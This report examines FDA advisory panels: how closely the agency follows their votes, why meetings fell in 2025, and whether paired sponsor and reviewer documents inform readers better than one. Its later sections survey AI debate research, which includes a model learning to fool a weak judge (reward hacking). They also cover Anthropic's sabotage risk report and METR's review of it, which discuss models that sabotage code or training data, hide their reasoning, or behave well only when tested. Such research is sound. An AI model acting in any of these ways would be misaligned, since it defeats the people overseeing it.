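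Panel membership matters more than usual here because the vote was narrow, and one or two different members could have reversed it. According to GAO, FDA regulations allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to appoint committee members directly. The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had supported the peptides, and Fidler described the result as a victory for Kennedy's agenda. These facts are a reason to check who appointed each voter and when, but they are not evidence that anyone chose the panel to produce this result.

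## Does the FDA call panels and follow their votes?

The FDA usually does what its panels recommend. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), compared votes at 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 with what the agency did next and found that they agreed 78% of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, by Daval and colleagues (2023), covers 409 meetings of drug panels from 2010 through 2021. Of the 298 votes the researchers could match with an FDA action, 88% agreed with that action.

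The rates differ after favorable and unfavorable votes, and they also depend on how long the researchers waited for the FDA to act. (The separate rates for Zhang and colleagues come from MedCity News.)

| Votes | FDA actions counted | Agreement after favorable votes | Agreement after unfavorable votes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: drugs and devices, 2008–2015 | Within a year | 77% | 81% | 78% |
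| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, 2010–2021 | Within a year | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Daval and colleagues: the same drugs | By November 2022 | 97% | 67% | 88% |

### Why the figures differ

One reason is that the studies cover different periods. Zhang and colleagues found 83 discordant decisions, in which the FDA departed from the majority vote. The agency was stricter than its panel in 62 of them, and almost half of those 62 date from 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval and colleagues' data start in 2010, so they exclude those two years.

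The studies also covered different products and decisions. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices, which Daval and colleagues left out. Zhang and colleagues also included 27 votes on safety measures, such as new warnings, where agreement was especially low. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA departed from 13 of these votes, in 12 cases by not taking the recommended step within a year. But safety votes explain little of the gap between the studies, because without them Zhang and colleagues' agreement rate would still be only about 80%.

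Each team also had to reduce a day of discussion to a single yes or no. Zhang told Brennan that choosing one voting question per meeting loses some nuance, such as members' hesitation about their own votes. Daval and colleagues treated a panel as favorable if a majority backed any use of the drug, even if it opposed others. Chaudhry and colleagues, whose study of temporary members covers 2017 through 2021, found 85% agreement within a year. They counted three tied votes as disagreements, and leaving those out would raise the figure to 88%.

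The time allowed between vote and approval matters most when judging whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is stricter. Daval and colleagues concluded that it more often approves drugs its panels opposed than withholds approval from drugs they favored. These results are compatible. One year after the votes in the later study, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that panels favored and had approved only eight that they opposed. By November 2022, only five of the favored drugs were still unapproved, while 20 opposed drugs had reached the market.

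This happens partly because of how the researchers counted approvals. A sponsor can submit more data after a rejection, and if the FDA then approves the drug, the researchers permanently count it as approved. Over time, agreement can therefore only rise for favorable votes and fall for unfavorable ones.

Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, wrote of the later figures that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", as quoted by Craven (2023) in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. The one-year figures give little support to that view. At least 12 of the 20 approvals came more than a year after the vote, when the FDA may have had evidence that the panel never saw.

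The FDA could have shown that evidence to its advisers, but it approved the 20 drugs without consulting them again. It did present such evidence to a second panel for six other drugs that a panel had initially opposed. Each time, the second panel voted in favor and the FDA approved the drug.

### Why agreement does not show influence

Some agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored its panels. In Daval and colleagues' study, panels favored 71% of the new drugs, and the FDA had approved 78% by November 2022. If the agency had approved that share without regard to the votes, the two would still have matched about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). They actually matched 88% of the time, so votes and decisions are clearly related.

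Daval and colleagues suggest that FDA decisions may match panel votes because advisers persuade the agency, because they predict what it was going to do anyway, or because the agency arranges the meeting to favor the decision it wants. The FDA chooses which products go to a panel, words the question and gives members its reviewers' assessment before they vote. A critical review, a negative vote and a rejection may also all result from the drug being weak.

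A better test would be whether the final decision followed the panel or the FDA's briefing document when the two disagreed. Daval and colleagues could not do this because they took the votes from meeting minutes and did not record the reviewers' position. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a panel's vote when the panel was divided. A strong majority may be harder to overrule, but it may also indicate an easy case.

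Individual cases are hard to classify too. In 2019 the cancer panel voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, partly on confidential early data from that trial, according to MedCity News. When the same panel later advised waiting for trial results before allowing a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, the FDA waited and then approved it. A simple tally would count both as approvals after a negative vote, although the FDA followed the panel's advice on pembrolizumab.

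According to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA does not usually say why it disagrees with a negative vote. They praised the agency's written response to the aducanumab panel as a model for other cases.

### The power not to ask

The FDA has even more freedom over whether to call a panel, because in most cases the law leaves the choice to the agency, as Daval and Kesselheim (2023) explain in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*. (Kesselheim is one of the three advisers who resigned over aducanumab.) Under a 2007 law, if a drug has no previously approved active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to a panel or summarize in its decision letter to the sponsor why it did not. An older regulation lists drugs that get priority for panel review, including those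 that cause "major scientific or public controversy", but Daval and Kesselheim consider the list nonbinding in practice.

Congress requires the FDA to consult a panel in only a few situations. For example, the agency must consult one before it issues regulations on pharmacy compounding, and when a sponsor contesting the expedited withdrawal of its drug asks for one. Congress required consultation for most decisions on medical devices in 1976 but dropped that requirement in 1990.

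The FDA has used its discretion to consult panels less often. According to Carome (2022), in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* column, panels had reviewed 55% of the new drugs the agency approved in 2010 and 59% of those in 2011, but only 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. Carome accused the agency of abusing this discretion and wanted Congress to limit it.

The pandemic cannot explain most of this decline, because in Daval and Kesselheim's data the number of approved drugs that had been before a panel had already fallen from 16 in 2015 to four in 2017. They also suggest that the FDA has become more selective, that meetings take too much preparation, or that the agency relies more on its own reviewers. The share later recovered somewhat. In 2023 panels reviewed 11 of the 55 novel drugs the FDA approved, or 20%, according to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

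These percentages include only approved drugs, so they omit any drug that the FDA rejected after a panel meeting. The agreement rates omit more, because they cover only decisions with a panel vote, and 94% of the new drugs approved in 2021 had none. So the FDA could follow nearly every panel vote and still make most of its decisions without one.

### How many panels met in 2025?

The FDA held far fewer advisory committee meetings after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reported 29 meetings in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. But the investment bank Jefferies counted seven in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

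Jefferies evidently counted something narrower, because its average for 2021 through 2024 was only 12 a year. It covered decisions on new drugs and new uses, whereas the FDA's panels also discuss general questions. In October 2025, for example, the vaccine panel met to choose flu strains. Jefferies also seems to have counted each application separately. The cancer panel considered four applications in May, including the one for UroGen's bladder cancer drug Zusduri, and other meetings considered Blenrep, SI-6603 and Rexulti, for a total of seven.

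The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, compared with 16% in Jefferies' figures for 2020 through 2024. It approved Zusduri and GSK's blood cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven votes are too few to establish that the rate has changed. If it were still 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time.

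The drop in meetings is much clearer, and it had both practical and political causes. Lawrence reported that in April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, fired most of the staff who knew how to organize panels. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze then kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for the May cancer meeting.

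### The case against panels on single drugs

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he thought the meetings took companies and the FDA a lot of work and were useful mainly for letting the public see how the agency operated. The FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters, which he said made the meetings redundant.

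Tidmarsh still wanted advice on questions that affect many products. A panel could discuss which endpoints to use in all trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle, instead of voting on one drug. This is the best part of his case, because a panel that meets after a trial can criticize the endpoint but cannot change it. The dispute over camizestrant in April 2026 was largely about a design that other companies might copy. But the FDA could not learn from general advice whether a particular drug's results were good enough.

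He soon seemed to back away from the plan in an interview with Endpoints News, according to BioSpace, and resigned in early November during an investigation into his conduct. Jefferies still treated the September announcement as a decision to phase out panels on individual drugs. No drug application went before a panel between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

Richard Pazdur, who replaced Tidmarsh for less than a month, supported panels. He told Lawrence that their main benefit was transparency, "especially when there is this potential for political influence". He also wanted simpler briefing documents and fuller disclosures from speakers. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF Health News that staff find it extremely useful to hear what other experts think before they make a final decision. A panel may therefore be worth the work even if few people outside the agency watch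 it.

Daval and Kesselheim replied on legal grounds in a February 2026 article, which Craven (2026) describes in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*. They concluded that the FDA cannot simply stop calling panels on new drugs, because the law requires these panels to meet "regularly and at appropriate intervals". The requirement would not guarantee a panel for any particular drug, since the agency could comply by holding a small number of meetings.

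In March 2026 an unnamed FDA official told reporters that panels were costly and slow, and that their members "do not do their homework". A department spokesman added that industry had complained about the cost. Yet Lawrence found that several companies had publicly asked for panels, and at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for nearsightedness in children, said it had spent millions of dollars preparing for a September 2025 meeting before the agency canceled it in August. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

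### What the FDA offered instead

When the FDA will not approve a product, it explains why to the sponsor in a complete response letter. The agency published a batch of 89 of these letters in September 2025 and said it would release later ones as it sent them. This made the agency more open, although Pink Sheet's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committees* notes that the letters collected were already public in the files of approved drugs. Before then, a panel meeting could be the public's best source of information on a rejected application. Zhang, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *FDA Advisory Committee Review of Supplemental Indications and Reasons for Non-Approval, 2008-2022*, studied panels on new uses that the FDA later refused to approve, and concluded that the discussions helped make those decisions transparent.

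However, a letter gives the FDA's reasons, and the public sees the sponsor's case only if the company publishes a reply. The biotech company Capricor published one after the FDA rejected its Duchenne cell therapy, deramiocel, in July 2025, but by then the agency had already decided, and no outside expert had questioned either side in public. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that a letter explains a decision, whereas a panel lets outsiders comment before the agency makes one.

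The FDA also does not issue a rejection letter when it approves a drug at the first attempt, so the letters are least useful to someone who thinks the agency has been too lenient, as critics of the aducanumab approval did.

The FDA's other substitute was a series of invited expert panels outside the advisory committee system. In July 2025 it held one on hormone therapy for menopause and another on the use of certain antidepressants during pregnancy. Craven reports that Daval and Kesselheim found that panelists at these meetings gave short individual presentations and did not discuss questions from the FDA, and that the agency did not screen them for conflicts of interest in advance. Many seemed to have been chosen because the administration already shared their views.

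That November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the change was based on the panel, though the panelists had made no joint recommendation. Makary may have been right about the warnings, but the panel was a poor test of his view because its members already agreed with him.

The panels' legality depends on what counts as a committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules on open meetings and records, but a 1993 appeals court decision limits the act to panels that give advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA says on its website that its panelists may make recommendations as individuals. Daval and Kesselheim call this exploiting a loophole, and think a court might reject the approach because the agency uses the panels much as it would use a committee. Kanter also thinks the panels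 were probably unlawful, but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing.

The public had less to read from the invited panels than from the letters. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit and attended the hormone meeting, said the public had no chance to review materials or comment on them. There was no document from an opposing side, and there was little opposition at the meeting.

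Sometimes the FDA made its case to the press instead. The official who criticized panels in March 2026 was on a call with reporters to attack UniQure's experimental treatment for Huntington's disease, which the company said had dramatically slowed the disease in a trial. Lawrence noted that previous administrations might have taken this dispute to a panel. A panel would have required written arguments from both sides and a named FDA speaker.

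### The restart in 2026

The cancer panel's meeting on April 30, 2026 was the first on a drug application in nine months. A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) warned that one day of meetings was not a lasting change, because the agency's leadership was unstable and some leaders were still skeptical of panels.

In June the vaccine panel backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which earlier in the year the FDA had refused to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July the compounding panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

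Later that month, the FDA held the panel on Capricor's therapy, deramiocel, that it had canceled a year earlier. In its briefing document, the agency wrote that deramiocel had missed the main and secondary endpoints set before the trial, and Capricor disputed this. The panel voted 9 to 3 against the therapy in a meeting that Fidler (2026) called contentious in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*.

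The next day the same committee voted 10 to 3 for RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had already rejected twice. The agency's decision was due by August 2, three days after the vote (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The FDA normally allows at least six weeks, so staff had very little time to act on anything new from the panel.

In November the FDA rejected deramiocel again, having reached the same decision in 2025 without a panel. This time it also accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised the results, according to *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026). The panel's vote may have made the rejection easier to defend, but there is no sign that it changed the outcome. *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (pharmaphorum, 2026) still presented the rejection as the agency taking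 its panel's advice, and a study of how often the FDA agrees with its panels would count it that way.

Medical device panels were also meeting. In September, one backed Grail's blood test for many types of cancer, though its members said the test should not replace recommended screening (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*).

No official total for 2026 has appeared. The meetings mentioned here, plus one on vaccine strains early in the year, bring the count to at least seven by the end of September, which is not enough to tell whether the year will pass the 14 meetings of 2025. Jefferies seems to count by application, and by that method the panels considered at least five drugs and biologics, compared with seven in 2025. Meetings have clearly resumed, but there is no evidence yet that they have returned to the 2024 level.

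On September 30 the agency began a nationwide search for new panel members, inviting scientists to apply for vacancies across its committees and separately seeking consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). Its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, praised panels for their "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny". His tone was very different from the anonymous official's in March.

A larger pool of candidates would help with the shortage of expertise, but it also matters who chooses the members. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. If that is still the practice, a panel is a weaker check on political influence than Pazdur had in mind. The sponsor and the review team would still have to publish their arguments, so outsiders could judge the evidence even if they distrusted the vote.

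The FDA has also renewed the charter of its cancer panel until September 2028 (FDA, 2026, *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal*). But the agency's leaders still decide which drugs the panel reviews, and those leaders keep changing. By December 1, Sara Brenner had replaced Diamantas as acting commissioner, and some analysts expected the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

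## When do two opposed accounts inform a reader better than one?

Nobody has compared FDA panels that read one briefing document with panels that read two, but research in economics and AI is relevant. Economists have worked out when a reader can rely on people with a stake in the decision. AI researchers have run experiments in which a judge reads one argument or two and then chooses between answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

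### Can a reader rely on interested parties?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered a seller who cannot lie but can leave things out. A buyer who knows what the seller could reveal can assume that anything omitted is unfavorable. The seller of the best product then reveals its quality so that buyers do not mistake it for something worse. The seller of the next best product then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. A reader who is suspicious and knows what to ask for therefore needs only one interested party's account.

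Panel members often don't know what to ask for, since a sponsor's document does not show which analyses the company ran and left out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for this when two parties have the same facts but want different decisions. If their interests conflict sharply enough, then whenever the reader is about to decide wrongly, one party will prefer the decision that the full facts support and can disclose a fact that changes the reader's mind. Even a naive reader then reaches the decision a fully informed one would.

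The FDA pair meets some of these conditions. The review team has the sponsor's trial data, down to individual patients, so it knows most of what the sponsor knows and can check the sponsor's claims. But as a public reviewer it has no duty to oppose the drug, and it does not want a rejection the way the sponsor wants an approval. In the aducanumab document, it mostly agreed with Biogen. A panel therefore cannot count on the reviewers to make the strongest case against a drug, though they also have little reason to hide evidence in its favor.

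### How much is silence worth?

Suppose a trial has a 30% chance of containing a damaging finding, and the sponsor never volunteers one. The sponsor also cannot prove that no such finding exists, so its document looks the same either way. A reader who sees no warning in it should still put the chance of a damaging finding at 30%.

Suppose there is also a second author who would find and report the problem 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 applications like this one, 300 have the problem. The second author reports it in 240 of them and misses it in 60. Neither document contains a warning in those 60 or in the 700 applications without the problem, so the risk when there is no warning is 60/760, or about 8%.

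| Chance that the second author finds and reports the problem | Risk if neither author mentions it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

A second author who would catch the problem only 20% of the time barely lowers the risk, so a reader would be wrong to take comfort from two documents that report no problem. The benefit of adding a second author depends on that author's access to the data and skill in analyzing it.

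It also depends on the second author being willing to agree. If the second author objected to every application, the fact of an objection would leave the risk at 30%, and readers would have to judge each objection entirely on its content. FDA reviewers are free to agree with a sponsor, so their agreement is informative. When they found no major deficiencies in the evidence that Moderna's flu vaccine worked, panel members had good reason to spend their time on something else.

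### Two advocates or one investigator?

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both interested parties with one who investigates alone. It finds that hearing both parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one side.

As a simplified example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company can prove a safe product is safe 90% of the time, and an opponent can prove an unsafe product is unsafe 50% of the time. An arbitrator working alone finds the truth 70% of the time, the average of the two, and guesses the other 30% of the time. Half of those guesses are wrong, so 15% of the rulings are wrong.

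An arbitrator who hears both parties can instead rule for whichever one brings proof, and rule the product unsafe if neither does. The arbitrator then errs only when a product is safe but its maker cannot prove it, which happens in 5% of all cases. The company's silence is evidence that the product is unsafe, because a company with a safe product could usually prove it. If both parties could prove their case 70% of the time, the arbitrator would again be wrong in 15% of cases. In this simple version, then, the benefit comes from one side being better informed.

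The law puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, who is usually the better informed party, so this part of the argument fits the FDA. But a panel should be careful about treating a sponsor's silence on an objection as evidence against the sponsor, who writes first and may not have anticipated the objection. The review team also investigates independently, so the FDA's system is a mixture of the two procedures.

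Other economists are less sure that advocates are better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the advantage of parties who know more against that of an ideal investigator who is neutral. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favorable evidence from each side, while the investigator takes the average of a sample. Neither method was always better. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, point out that a party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. Opponents of a drug rarely have the money to reanalyze a large trial, but the FDA's reviewers do that work whether or not the drug has opponents.

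### Who has a reason to look for bad news?

These models mostly concern evidence somebody already has. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would go to the trouble of finding it. Suppose there may be evidence for expanding a program and separate evidence for cutting it, and an employer can base an investigator's reward only on the final decision. The program stays as it is if the investigator finds nothing, or finds both kinds of evidence and they cancel out.

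An employer who rewards "no change" rewards an investigator for doing nothing. One who rewards change gives the investigator a reason to stop after the first discovery, since a second might cancel it. Using two advocates avoids the problem, because each is paid only for finding evidence for their own side.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that this model depends on the decision maker being able to commit to paying people according to the outcome. The FDA pair meets this condition only on the sponsor's side. The sponsor earns a great deal from approval, but the agency does not pay its reviewers for rejections. Reviewers look for weaknesses because that is their job, a motive the model leaves out. Kartik and colleagues also found that in their own model, where nobody can commit to such payments, experts investigate less when others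 investigate more. A decision maker may even prefer to hear from only one biased expert when an opposed one is also available.

A second party can also lead the first to reveal more. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), the parties have different evidence, which they can hide but not falsify. A party that hides bad news expects the other's evidence to move the reader back toward the truth, on average, so hiding it achieves less. If hiding it also has a drawback of its own, such as the risk that an auditor will expose it, the party discloses more than it would have alone.

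However, the same pull also helps a party that withholds favorable evidence. If disclosure requires legal work or gives away trade secrets, the party may withhold the evidence and rely partly on the other party's evidence to persuade the reader. The reader can then be worse off with two parties than with one, even if the parties want opposite decisions. Sponsors face both these burdens of disclosure and the risk of exposure if they withhold evidence. For safety data, the risk of exposure is probably larger, because the FDA has the records and can publish what a sponsor leaves out.

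### What happens when AI models argue before a judge?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single model that argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success with debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

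| Judge | No help | Lone advocate | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges did better with debate than with a lone advocate on all nine, but the comparison favored debate because the researchers made the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

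Much of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters revealing passages that the judge could not read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites similar evidence from an earlier experiment, in which many human errors occurred because the lone advocate obscured the relevant text. Panel members are in a similar position to those judges because they cannot examine the raw trial data.

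More recent experiments have used readers who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on obscure scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after reading a lone advocate was about 50%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate readers started below the 50% expected from guessing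 and finished only a little above it.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of several readers. Votes weighted by each reader's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss a debate they had just read added nothing. FDA panel members are specialists and can question both sides, so their discussions may help more. Still, some of a panel's benefit may come simply from having several people read the documents and vote.

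### A critic who is free to agree

FDA reviewers are more like critics than debaters, because they read the sponsor's case and can accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on programming and logic problems. One AI model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

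The critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said.

In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once they had its opinion. One judge worked through the problem itself in at least two-thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. A panel that trusts the FDA's document too readily could also do too little checking of its own.

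On the programming problems, a second advocate for the proposed answer did not help as much as a critic. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so rebuttals added little. If human readers are similar, sponsors may lose less than they think by having no written reply to the FDA. But these results come from five combinations of models working on problems with definite answers, so they are weak evidence about a panel that has to decide whether a benefit is worth a risk.

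### False balance

Two documents of similar length and tone can make a question look open even when the evidence strongly favors one side. Critics of journalism call this false balance. A common example is a news program that gives a climate scientist and a climate skeptic equal time.

Kenton and colleagues let a model choose which answer to defend. They found signs that adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but it made the judge much more accurate when the model had chosen wrongly. Whether an opponent is worth having therefore depends on how often the first party is wrong. For example, if an opponent lowers accuracy by 3 points when the first party is right and raises it by 20 when the first party is wrong, it helps overall only if the first party is wrong more than about 13% of the time.

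Some of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested also did worse after reading both sides. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that smaller drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. A judge that is usually right without debate has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that a well-argued case for the wrong side could change.

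The paired briefing documents have some protection against false balance because FDA reviewers do not have to invent an objection and can withdraw one, as they did over a chart in the camizestrant document. The aducanumab document had the opposite fault of making a divided agency look united.

### Persuasive skill

A skilled advocate is more likely to mislead a reader when no one argues the other side. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone advocate was more persuasive. Skill improved accuracy in the debates because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

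The result may be different if only one side has the skill. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective mysteries and chose the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong early framing, without changing the facts. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. However, the researchers used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect.

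One side can win a debate just by writing more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time. This is one reason to favor the page limit on sponsors in the FDA's combined format.

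Knowing a subject gives readers some protection against misleading arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false claims in conversations with people. Both kinds of argument were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer, but people who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. FDA panel members should therefore be harder to mislead than most readers of the same documents, at least within their own specialties.

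### Shared blind spots

A second account adds little if its author is likely to leave out the same things. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), a decision maker never benefits from consulting two experts who are biased in the same direction. The model is about bias, but honest authors can also overlook the same problem.

In the earlier example, a second author who catches 80% of problems reduces the risk to 8%. A third author with the same skill would reduce it to less than 2% if the second and third authors made their mistakes independently. If they missed exactly the same problems, the risk would stay at 8%. Two AI-written briefs could miss the same problems if related models drafted them.

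Both briefing documents rest on the same trials, which the sponsor designed and ran. FDA reviewers can reanalyze the results, but if a trial was too short to reveal a side effect, neither side can report it. Reviewers can also lose their independence, as the FDA's neurology office did when it spent a year analyzing aducanumab's trials with Biogen. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) describes a trade-off between an adviser who shares a leader's views but has similar information and a more biased adviser who has independent information. A hostile reviewer with separate data might therefore be more useful to a panel than a neutral reviewer with the sponsor's data.

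Readers can also share blind spots. Carro and colleagues had groups of seven AI judges discuss each debate before giving a final answer. In groups of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In groups of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often than a correct one (27.8% against 11.1%).

### Disputes that readers cannot settle

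Milgrom and Roberts assumed that a reader can verify whatever the parties produce, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could rely on genuine quotes from the story. Many disputes between sponsors and reviewers are harder to check because they are about method. In the dispute over camizestrant and the QT interval, a panel member who did not know the field could learn that experts disagreed, but not who was right.

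Hearing more from each side may not help a committee member who cannot choose between the two methods. But if a document explains what the disagreement depends on, as the FDA's did, that member can at least see that the drug's safety is still in question and ask for another study.

The agency can also make sure someone on the panel is able to judge the dispute, as the biostatistician Scott Emerson was at the aducanumab meeting.

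## Which AI safety documents already come in developer and independent versions?

Some AI developers already publish safety reports on their models that outside organizations then review in writing. The longest series comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. As with separate sponsor and agency documents at the FDA, the company writes first and the reviewer sees confidential evidence behind its claims. But no panel reads the two documents, and the company alone decides whether to deploy the model.

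### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first report as practice for a document that its safety policy would require only for more capable models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model could hide a weakness in code it writes for its developer, or corrupt the training data for the next model.

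METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but questioned part of its argument. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic relied partly on reading that reasoning to catch bad intentions. METR thought the model might pursue a bad goal without writing it down, especially if training had discouraged it from revealing such thoughts. The model might also behave well in tests because it recognizes them as tests, a problem called evaluation awareness. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

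The review also uncovered a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, and Anthropic at first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside reader could not have caught the mistake, because Anthropic's answers about the assumptions are still private. METR tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

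The two sides exchanged drafts for about two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism and wrote that the exercise had led to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. Exchanging drafts improved the report, but it also meant that the published pair showed mostly the remaining disagreements.

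Anthropic cut some details about training and internal research from the public version. METR had the full text and thought the cuts were reasonable. No decision depended on the report or METR's assessment of it, because people were already using Opus 4 and Anthropic (2025) noted in the report that the model had not reached the capability level at which the policy would require such a case.

### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

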